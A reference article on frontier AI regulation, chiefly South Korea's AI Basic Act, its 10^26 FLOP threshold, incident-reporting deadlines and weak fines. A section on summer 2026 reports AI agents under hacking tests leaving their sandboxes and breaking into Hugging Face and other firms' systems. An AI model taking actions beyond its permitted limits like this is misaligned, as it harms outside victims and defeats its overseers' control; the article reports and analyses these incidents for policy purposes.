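# Frontier AI law in South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

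## Frontier AI and the test for anticipatory safety law

Frontier AI law is the body of rules that governments apply, or plan to apply, to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single company trains each of these models at great expense, and millions of people then use it for tasks such as writing, programming and research. South Korea has a statute with a safety duty for the largest models. China requires providers to file algorithms and generative AI services with the state. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers, and its government has promised a bill since 2024 but has not introduced one. Whether any of this counts as safety regulation made ahead of a disaster depends on what one means by a frontier model, a binding rule and "ahead".

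### What a frontier model is

Frontier AI has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in its survey of competing definitions, some of which treat the term as hype. Most definitions compare a model's capabilities with those of other models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed around the Seoul summit of 2024, describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones. Other definitions also specify a period of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the best performers on general capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

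Under any of these definitions, a model can drop out of the category without changing, because competitors' models have improved. Researchers can work with such a definition, but a company about to spend a hundred million dollars on training wants to know beforehand whether the law will apply, and it cannot tell from "among the best in the world at the time". Legislators have therefore looked for a numerical criterion.

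### Why legislators count operations

They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 of those chips busy for a year.

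Heim and Koessler's case for the measure rests on a chain of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Its advantages are mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute from the planned design and the amount of data before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally reduces capability. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's design. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, on an optimistic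 price assumption, so a university group will not cross that threshold by accident.

From this they conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to identify which developers a regulator should question, and that the safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of its capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches much the same view and adds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same figure, along with two further conditions.

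Training compute has become a less reliable proxy in some respects. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that both reinforcement learning (a further kind of training) and the computing power a model uses while answering were increasingly important. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, and perhaps only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each question. If these figures are roughly right, a developer could reach the same capability with a hundredth of the training compute. *Beyond Training* finds no existing regime that attaches a duty to computation after training.

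Growth causes the opposite problem, because fixed thresholds cover more models as training compute rises. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about twenty months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028 (median estimates), and the number above 10^26 from none to 81. Regulators in the regimes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared also depend on developers' self-reported figures. A compute threshold still seems a reasonable way to identify which developers to question, but it is a rather weak indicator of whether a model is dangerous.

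### What gives a rule its force

A legislature passes a statute, courts enforce it, and only the legislature can repeal it. A ministry or regulator issues an administrative measure under powers given to it by statute. The measure also binds companies, and officials can write and amend it much faster than a legislature can pass or amend a statute, but its penalties must be based on a higher law. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are an administrative measure. A technical standard sets out how to build or test something, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it or a regulator refuses approval to anyone who does not meet it. A company can leave a voluntary agreement, such as those that give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models, without breaking the law.

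The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But a government's request is only partly voluntary when the government can also restrict a company's models. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order that invited AI companies to give the US government 30 days' access to models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that week, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, the government imposed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone.

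China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, its rules on synthetic media on 10 January 2023 and the Interim Measures on 15 August 2023. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit and set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and renamed the institute in February 2025. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 announced plans for legislation on the most powerful models. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a private member's bill on artificial superintelligence, but by early December 2026 the UK government had still not introduced a bill of its own.

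### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether to legislate early or late is an old problem in technology policy. David Collingridge gave the standard statement of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that people cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

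*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but nobody could foresee lead in petrol or city smog. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

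Collingridge's answer was to make decisions easy to correct rather than to forecast better. He wanted people to discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. In AI law, that would favour a threshold that a ministry can revise over one that only a new act of parliament can change. Croy objected that ease of correction costs money, and that someone who cannot predict anything also cannot tell how much to spend on it. He also thought total ignorance was rare. People in 1990 could say much more about the likely effects of an electric car than people in 1908 could about a petrol one, and most technologies fall somewhere in between.

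Frontier AI seems to fall in Croy's middle ground. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) uses the term anticipatory governance for the capacity to manage a technology while effective intervention is still possible. Anticipatory safety regulation is narrower, covering only binding rules made against a severe harm before it has occurred. Legislators who wanted to write such rules for AI had forecasts to work from, but until recently many of them did not believe the forecasts.

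### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and spoke publicly about the incident on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

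Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and that it was still trying to reach the third. On 4 August AISI reported 17 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in its own tests. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026) adds that models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also acted outside permitted limits. Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed a case from May.

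Assessments of how serious the incidents were differ. The law firm Lowenstein points out that none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed took place in ordinary commercial use. The agents were running with reduced safeguards or under permissive conditions, and the failures had different causes. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, places the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Hugging Face case meets the first part of that definition. Whether it meets the second is arguable, though it counts against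 OpenAI that the victim ended the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

The summer of 2026 is a dividing line in the history of AI law. Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Before July 2026, anyone writing a rule against loss of control relied on forecasts and laboratory results, and had to persuade people who considered the danger science fiction. Lawmakers can now point to named victims. The Korean vote of 2024 and the Chinese measures of 2022 and 2023 predate the incidents. Sobel's bill followed them, and Mondaq (2026) presents it as a response.

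The distinction is not exact. The incidents killed nobody and fell well short of a catastrophe, so a law passed in 2027 could still be anticipatory about worse incidents. An early date also proves little by itself, since a government may have made an early rule for a different purpose.

### Five questions for any rule

Dates alone, then, do not sort the three systems. The following test is this reference's own; no legislature or court uses it.

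1. Does the rule name a severe harm from advanced capability?
2. Does the duty apply before release?
3. Does it bind the model's developer?
4. Does it cover any model that exists?
5. Can an authority demand evidence and halt the model?

The question about harm separates safety rules from rules with other aims. Severe harm here means something like mass casualties, a crippling cyberattack or loss of control. The question about release exists because a company cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after publishing it. The summer's incidents happened during testing, before release, so a duty that begins at launch would not have covered them. Peter Wallich, a former AISI policy expert, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover what companies do with models internally.

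The developer matters because it can change how it trains the model, which a firm that builds a service on someone else's model often cannot do. The question about existing models is meant to identify laws that apply to nothing. For instance, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 South Korean officials believed no model anywhere met their criteria. The question about evidence and halting is whether anyone outside the company can check its claims and act on the result.

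Content control and industrial policy are easy to confuse with safety regulation. Content control governs what a system may say or show, regardless of its capability to cause physical or economic damage. Industrial policy is state action to build up a domestic industry through money, infrastructure, procurement or light regulation. For example, a hypothetical content rule might require any company that offers a public chatbot to show the internet regulator before launch that the chatbot will not insult the head of state, and allow the regulator to inspect the results and take the chatbot offline. A hypothetical subsidy rule might have the industry ministry give half-price time on state computers to any domestic company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and files a yearly report.

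| Question | Invented content rule | Invented subsidy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm from advanced capability? | No; a weak model can insult someone just as well | No; the aim is growth |
| Before release? | Yes | The aid arrives before release, but no safety duty comes with it |
| Binds the developer? | Only if the developer also runs the chatbot | Only if the developer wants the aid |
| Covers a model that exists? | Yes, every public chatbot | Yes, if a domestic company has trained one that large |
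| Evidence and halt? | Yes, though the evidence concerns answers only | The ministry can demand the report and end the aid; the model stays in use |

The content rule does well on every criterion except harm, but a rule that names no severe harm is not safety regulation, however strict it is. Counting the criteria a rule satisfies would therefore be a mistake. A compute threshold reveals little about a law's purpose, since even the subsidy rule contains one.

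Real laws are more mixed than these. Legislators often combine funding for industry with duties on it in the same act, because different supporters want different parts. Jie reports the Korean ministry's view that the AI Basic Act exists primarily to foster growth and also introduces baseline safeguards. A single duty can also have two aims. If the invented regulator also checked whether the chatbot helps people build weapons, the same inspection would serve both content control and safety. The five questions therefore apply to each duty separately, not to a whole act.

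One can object that only a law's effect should count, not its purpose. For example, legislators wrote California's frontier AI statute for frontier safety, but it did not apply to the most conspicuous case of its first year. The statute, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED found that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, so OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under it. Conversely, a censorship inspection that delays every launch might happen to hold back a dangerous model.

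Much of this seems right, which is why four of the five questions concern a rule's reach and powers and only one concerns its stated target. But a rule's effect cannot fully replace its purpose as a test, because the absence of harm can mean either that a preventive rule worked or that there was no danger to begin with. An accidental benefit is also fragile. Officials who delay a launch because a model expresses forbidden opinions will approve it once it avoids them, whatever else it can do. If an authority has used its powers, its record should outweigh the wording of the law. Otherwise the wording is the only evidence, and any verdict has to stay provisional.

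## South Korea's safety duty on the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 after merging 19 bills into one. Five of the bills came from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both jointly, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Assembly had already passed an amending act on 30 December 2025, and the last of its provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendments mostly added support for the industry and for the use of AI in public bodies.

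The Act states its duties in general terms. An Enforcement Decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly, sets the numbers. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which both promotes and regulates the AI industry, then issues binding notices and non-binding guidelines. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, said the draft guidelines were 400 pages long. ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026) quotes a company representative complaining that firms had to study the decree, notices and guidelines by themselves to work out which rules applied to them.

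Most companies will be affected by the Act's rules on high-impact and generative AI rather than by Article 32, the safety duty on the largest models. High-impact AI means systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and loans, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Providers must check whether a product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask MSIT for a ruling. If it is, the provider must run a risk management plan, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, assign people to supervise the system and keep records for five years, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Providers of generative AI must tell users beforehand that a product runs on AI and must label its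 output, and labels on deepfakes must be clearly recognisable to users. MSIT has read the high-impact category narrowly. It said in January 2026 that only fully self-driving vehicles qualified at that time, and by September companies had asked for only about ten rulings, as 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reports. A system can fall under both these rules and Article 32, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

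### The three conditions

Article 32 leaves its own scope to the Enforcement Decree. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system counts as high-performance AI, and the safety duty applies, only if all of the following are true:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- It applies state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

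김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, confirmed in November 2026 that a model must meet all the conditions. English summaries do not always make this clear. The law firm Cooley gives only the compute figure. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an earlier draft that covered systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". That wording could have let the ministry bring in a small but dangerous model, whereas now even a very large model can fall outside the duty if it fails one of the other conditions.

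The Stimson Center and *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both make another common mistake. They state the threshold "per second", which would measure how fast a computer runs. The threshold in the decree is the total computation used in training, however long training takes.

The compute condition is the only one a developer can check by calculation. Whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on how it compares with other models, which brings back the uncertainty that a numerical criterion was supposed to remove.

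The risk condition is partly circular. Article 32 requires developers to assess their systems' risks, but they have to know something about those risks to tell whether the article applies. MSIT says it will consider a model's design aims and degree of risk together, according to *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*, a report by the broadcaster SBS on a ministry briefing in January 2026. A company representative told ZDNet Korea that nobody knew what form this judgement would take. Article 33 gives companies a formal way to ask whether their system counts as high-impact AI. The list of articles published by KLRI (2026), the Korean legislation research institute, shows no counterpart for high-performance AI.

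### How much training reaches 10^26

A standard approximation makes the compute condition concrete. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text: roughly two to produce a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters and do so. Total compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those N counts only the active ones.

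Take a model with 400 billion active parameters. If its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25,

which is just under the Korean threshold. With 45 trillion tokens the total is 1.08 × 10^26, just over it. The line for this model runs at about 41.7 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore tell from its plans whether it will cross the threshold, and a developer close to the line can stay under it by leaving out a few per cent of the text. It would probably lose a little capability, but not much.

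Whether later training counts matters for models near the computation threshold. MSIT drafted a notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duty, and BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on it on 24 August 2026. Article 3 of the draft counts all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning. Developers may exclude computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in performance, but the draft does not define a material contribution. Computation that a finished model uses to answer questions does not count as training.

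The draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. If a company substantially changes a system and the change brings the system within Article 32, that company takes on the whole duty. BSA objects that fine-tuning is routine, that "substantial" is undefined, and that the modifying company knows little about the original training data, design or test results. That company would still have to document everything, while the original developer would have no duty because its own model was below the threshold.

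This seems right in principle, but it would probably happen rarely. A second company that took the model that stopped at 9.6 × 10^25 operations would need another 4 × 10^24 to reach the threshold, which by the same formula means training on about 1.7 trillion more tokens. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at around 1% of the total compute, about a quarter of what would be needed here. A heavier phase of reinforcement learning, equal to 5% of the original run, would cross the threshold, but few companies other than the original developer are likely to attempt one. In practice, the second company also cannot do this calculation unless the first discloses how much compute it used.

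According to SBS, ministry officials said in January 2026 that practically no existing model, in Korea or abroad, had met the standard for the duty to apply. ZDNet Korea reports only that no Korean model qualified. Neither report gives compute figures for individual models, and it is unclear whether the officials meant the compute condition alone or all three conditions.

The claim is less certain if it refers to compute alone. If training compute doubles about every six months, a developer whose largest run took 5 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 would have reached 10^26 by the middle of 2025. Even if a foreign developer had already crossed that threshold, the officials could still have been correct if they had found that its model did not meet the risk condition. Because the test combines compute and risk, outsiders would find the officials' statement very hard to check.

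### What a developer must do

A developer whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. The developer must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. ZDNet Korea describes the duty as beginning at the development stage, earlier than most AI rules apply.

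As BSA, Shin & Kim and 김 describe Article 32, the developer reports to the minister but does not need approval or have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government advice for American exporters, recommends that companies assess their compliance before launch. This recommendation is meant to help companies avoid breaking the law and does not describe a licensing requirement.

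The draft notice defines a risk as the possibility that a system infringes someone's life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in its life cycle, together with the severity of the potential damage. A safety incident occurs when a malfunction or similar cause turns such a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. The developer must report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within seven days of that first report, it must describe its initial response. Within 15 days of the first report, it must explain the cause, the extent of the damage, what it did about remaining risks and how it will prevent a recurrence.

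These are short deadlines by international standards, as the figures that BSA and 김 give for other laws show.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| South Korea, draft notice | 24 hours for the first report, then 7 and 15 days for the follow-ups |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

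BSA wants a longer first deadline and no fixed date for the final report. It argues that a company may be unable to establish the cause in 15 days and that staff would be writing reports when they should be securing the system. It also notes that the draft does not say whether the reporting period starts when a company first suspects an incident, has good reason to believe one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA prefers that the period start at confirmation.

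In the Hugging Face case, the first Korean report would have been due on 20 July 2026, a day after OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, if the 24-hour period began at suspicion. If the period begins only when the company confirms an incident, the company largely controls the due date. The 24-hour report only has to state that something happened, so the case for delaying it seems weaker than the case for allowing more time to report causes.

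BSA's objection to the definitions is stronger. Basic rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property, reputation and the choice of an occupation, so a reportable incident is hard to tell from an ordinary error. BSA expects companies to report too much, and warns that some might look for fewer risks because a risk that materialises becomes an incident. It would limit reporting to death, serious injury and major damage to property.

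A narrower definition would miss some incidents, however, as California's did with the Hugging Face intrusion. The Korean definition, as BSA gives it, makes no exception for evaluations, and a break-in at another company could well infringe that company's property rights or its users' privacy. It is less clear that Article 32 covers a model still in testing, because the Act applies to companies that develop AI and provide it, and an unreleased model has no Korean users.

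On 24 August 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, the notice was still a draft. BSA asked MSIT to postpone the notice until a study group the ministry set up in March 2026 had finished reviewing the Act. BSA sits on that group and expects it to reconsider whether cumulative compute is the right measure, whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems companies build from them, and who should bear it. BSA argues that companies would otherwise prepare for rules that might soon change. The same reasoning would justify postponing almost any rule in a field that changes this quickly.

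### Foreign developers

The Act applies to companies outside Korea if their systems affect users or markets there. Since most frontier developers are foreign, MSIT needs somebody within reach whom it can contact. Article 36 therefore requires a company without an address or place of business in Korea to name a domestic representative if it meets any one of these criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $681 million, by Cooley's conversion);
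- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year;
- more than a million Korean users a day on average in the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative can be a company or law firm based in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily. The representative submits the results of the Article 32 safety work to MSIT, asks for rulings on high-impact AI and supports the measures that high-impact systems require. MSIT can fine a company up to 30 million won for failing to name a representative.

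The revenue criteria probably cover most developers that could reach the compute threshold. A company that can pay about $70 million for one training run usually earns more than the 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services. The criteria could exclude a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but not yet sold anything.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, proposes abolishing the revenue and user thresholds because they are, it argues, arbitrary and treat foreign firms unequally. It says stricter oversight should begin only when the authorities designate a system as high-impact, wherever its provider is based. This would treat firms more equally, but a foreign developer could then train a model with far more than 10^26 operations, offer it for general use in Korea outside the high-impact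 fields, and have no representative in the country to submit its safety results under Article 32.

### From an investigation to a fine

MSIT enforces the Act in steps. Article 40 lets it open a fact-finding investigation and order a company to correct a breach, and Article 43 lets it impose fines. Asia Business Daily reports that the decree allows the ministry to skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if it judges that someone complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials.

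The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. According to Cooley, the breaches that can lead to a fine are failing to notify users that a product uses AI, failing to name a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A breach of Article 32 is not on that list, and Shin & Kim's duty-by-duty account of the Act's sanctions lists no fine for it either. A developer that never assesses the risks of a frontier model thus breaks the law, but MSIT could fine it for that only if it refused an order to comply.

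This means, oddly, that MSIT needs no prior order to fine a shop that doesn't tell customers its help page runs on AI, but must give a developer that ignores the danger of a frontier model a chance to comply before fining it.

The order may matter more than the fine. Cooley says that MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, and for a company with a million Korean users a day, a suspension would cost far more than 30 million won. But if the company kept the service running, the fine under the Act would again be 30 million won, about 0.03% of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting chips for one training run at the threshold. The system seems to rely on companies obeying orders for other reasons, such as their reputation or their wish to keep doing business in Korea. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models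 up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum under that rule would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

For now, MSIT is barely using even these powers. In October 2025 CCIA asked for a moratorium of at least six months and preferably a year, because companies would see the final decree only weeks before they had to comply. The ministry granted at least a year, so the grace period runs until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. During this period MSIT will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Article 32 will therefore generally go unenforced, since a fine depends on an order and an order normally depends on an investigation.

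The ministry has concentrated on advice instead. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). 서울신문's account from the same month of how the ministry was applying the Act mentions guidelines and requests for rulings, but no inspection or fine. This is expected under the grace period, and it leaves no record of enforcement to compare with the wording of the law.

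### Is the threshold too high or too crude?

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* collects complaints that the decree covers too little and postpones penalties for too long. The Act let the government add fields to the high-impact list, but the draft decree added none, leaving out surveillance systems, among others. IAPP goes further, arguing that MSIT delayed what it could and narrowed the rest until it applied to as few companies as possible. It sees the compute threshold as part of this pattern. The EU's threshold is a tenth of Korea's. Training the model in the example above on 40 trillion tokens would take nearly ten times the EU's threshold but still fall outside Article 32.

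Much of this criticism concerns high-impact AI, but it applies at least as well to Article 32. SBS reports the ministry's estimate that about 1,800 of some 2,500 Korean AI companies fall under the Act as a whole. The ministry said that practically no companies fell under Article 32.

A rule that covers nobody on its first day has some merit. Legislators who wait until a dangerous model exists are late, and a published threshold lets developers know what to expect as they plan larger training runs. Growth in compute should also bring more models into the category without any change in the law. This defence works well for the compute condition but less well for the conditions on technology and risk, which do not become easier to meet as training runs grow and could keep the category nearly empty for as long as the ministry prefers.

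Industry groups have the opposite complaint, that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Company representatives told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10^26 operations is not necessarily dangerous to society, and one called it hasty to treat a powerful service as a danger because it makes good deepfakes. The same person warned that without a clear standard, companies might lose the will to develop such models. In ITIF's Korean-language report, *통합적 접근의 명암*, 김 and 오마르 (2025) extend the argument to labelling rules and high-impact designations, which they group with compute thresholds as duties about process. They say these duties add paperwork and waste resources without making companies more accountable. ITIF would rather have the authorities define outcomes and test whether systems achieve them.

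MSIT replied that the figure is one way to address future risks in advance, not an absolute test. ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry has not proposed an alternative. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy, said the government does not consider the Act complete and compared it to a vehicle that sets off with its doors still open. He wants to apply it for a while, fix what is missing and build agreement along the way. Because the figure is set in a decree, this approach is close to what Collingridge recommended.

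The two sides disagree less about compute than they appear to, since hardly anyone claims that 10^26 operations make a model dangerous. The Korean rule uses the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, but in place of the capability tests they wanted, it has two conditions that the decree does not explain. ITIF's proposed outcome-based tests would partly fill that gap, although ITIF presents them as a reason to drop thresholds. For Article 32, the criticism that the rule is nearly empty seems closer to the truth than the complaint about burden. Uncertainty does burden a company near the threshold, but the duty currently applies to almost nobody and carries no fine of its own, so it cannot be much of a burden on the industry.

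Some members of the Assembly appear to agree. Members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the existing law inadequate for such models. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and colleagues, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the security risks when it connects to outside systems. They introduced it on 25 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Other bills would loosen the Act, for example by exempting simple image editing from the labelling duty.

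The government is moving more cautiously. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September that Korea was in no position to slow down development. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a common framework for AI legislation, which 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* describes. By then, members of the Assembly elected in 2024 had proposed 477 AI bills, compared with 170 in the whole previous term. The framework gives priority to amending the AI Basic Act over passing new statutes, and provides for a rapid response once a danger to life, physical safety or other basic rights has materialised. A separate task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to propose ten projects for the national AI action plan.

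## Industrial promotion in South Korea's AI Basic Act

Article 32 is one of 46 articles in the AI Basic Act, and most of the others impose no restrictions. According to the Stimson Center, Korean lawmakers describe 80 to 90% of the Act as promotion rather than restriction. Readers can roughly check that figure against the list of articles that KLRI publishes.

### Counting the articles

The count below includes each article of the amended Act once, regardless of length, under its main purpose. For Chapters II to IV, this follows the Act's own division into institutions, promotion, and ethics and trust. The other chapters mix purposes, so their articles are classified individually. For example, Article 37, which requires the government to find money for the AI industry, counts as promotion, while Article 40, on investigations, is grouped with the two penalty articles.

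| Main purpose | Articles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of the industry | 13–26 (with 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3), 37 | 18 | 39% |
| Safety, ethics and trust | 27–36 | 10 | 22% |
| Institutions and planning | 6–12 | 7 | 15% |
| Investigations and sanctions | 40, 42, 43 | 3 | 7% |
| Definitions and administration | 1–5, 38, 39, 41 | 8 | 17% |

Promotion is the largest group, with 39% of the articles, but that is far below the lawmakers' figure of 80%. Their figure is right only if every article counts as promotion unless it imposes a duty on companies or enforces one. Articles 31 to 36 contain the duties, and Articles 40 and 43 enforce them, which leaves 38 of the 46 articles, or 83%. Those 38 include the definitions, the article on the Korean AI Safety Institute, and Article 42, which sets the Act's only prison term, of up to three years. ITIF explains that Article 42 applies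 to people who leak a company's confidential information after learning it through their work under the Act.

Article 6, on the national AI master plan, could be counted under promotion because that is its stated aim, and Article 12 under safety and trust because it is the legal basis of the safety institute. Moving both would give 19 articles on promotion and 11 on safety and trust, which hardly changes the ratio. The amendment of December 2025 shows a clearer shift toward promotion. It combined nine bills, according to MLex (2025), and added three articles to the original 43, all in the promotion chapter.

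This kind of count gives an article that imposes a binding duty the same weight as one that permits spending. Many of the promotion articles only authorise government support, and the state already budgeted 3.3 trillion won for AI in 2025, before the Act was in force. The budget is probably a better guide to the government's priorities than the number of articles.

### What the state offers companies

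Article 13 lets the government fund research and its commercial use. The criteria for projects in the 2025 draft decree were support for growth and jobs, economic benefits and feasibility. The article also lists research on safety functions, privacy and social impact, so some of the promotion money is meant for safety. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove these priorities, arguing that research needs change faster than statutes.

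Under Article 15, MSIT must run a central platform for training data. Private companies should be able to use it for free, though the ministry may collect fees in some cases. Article 23 lets national and local governments designate AI clusters, areas where companies and research bodies receive money and technical help for working near each other. Article 24 provides for sites where companies can test and certify products. Under Article 25, the government must promote data centres, help small firms and research institutes use them, and spread them across the regions. Article 20 requires the government to revise other laws to support the industry.

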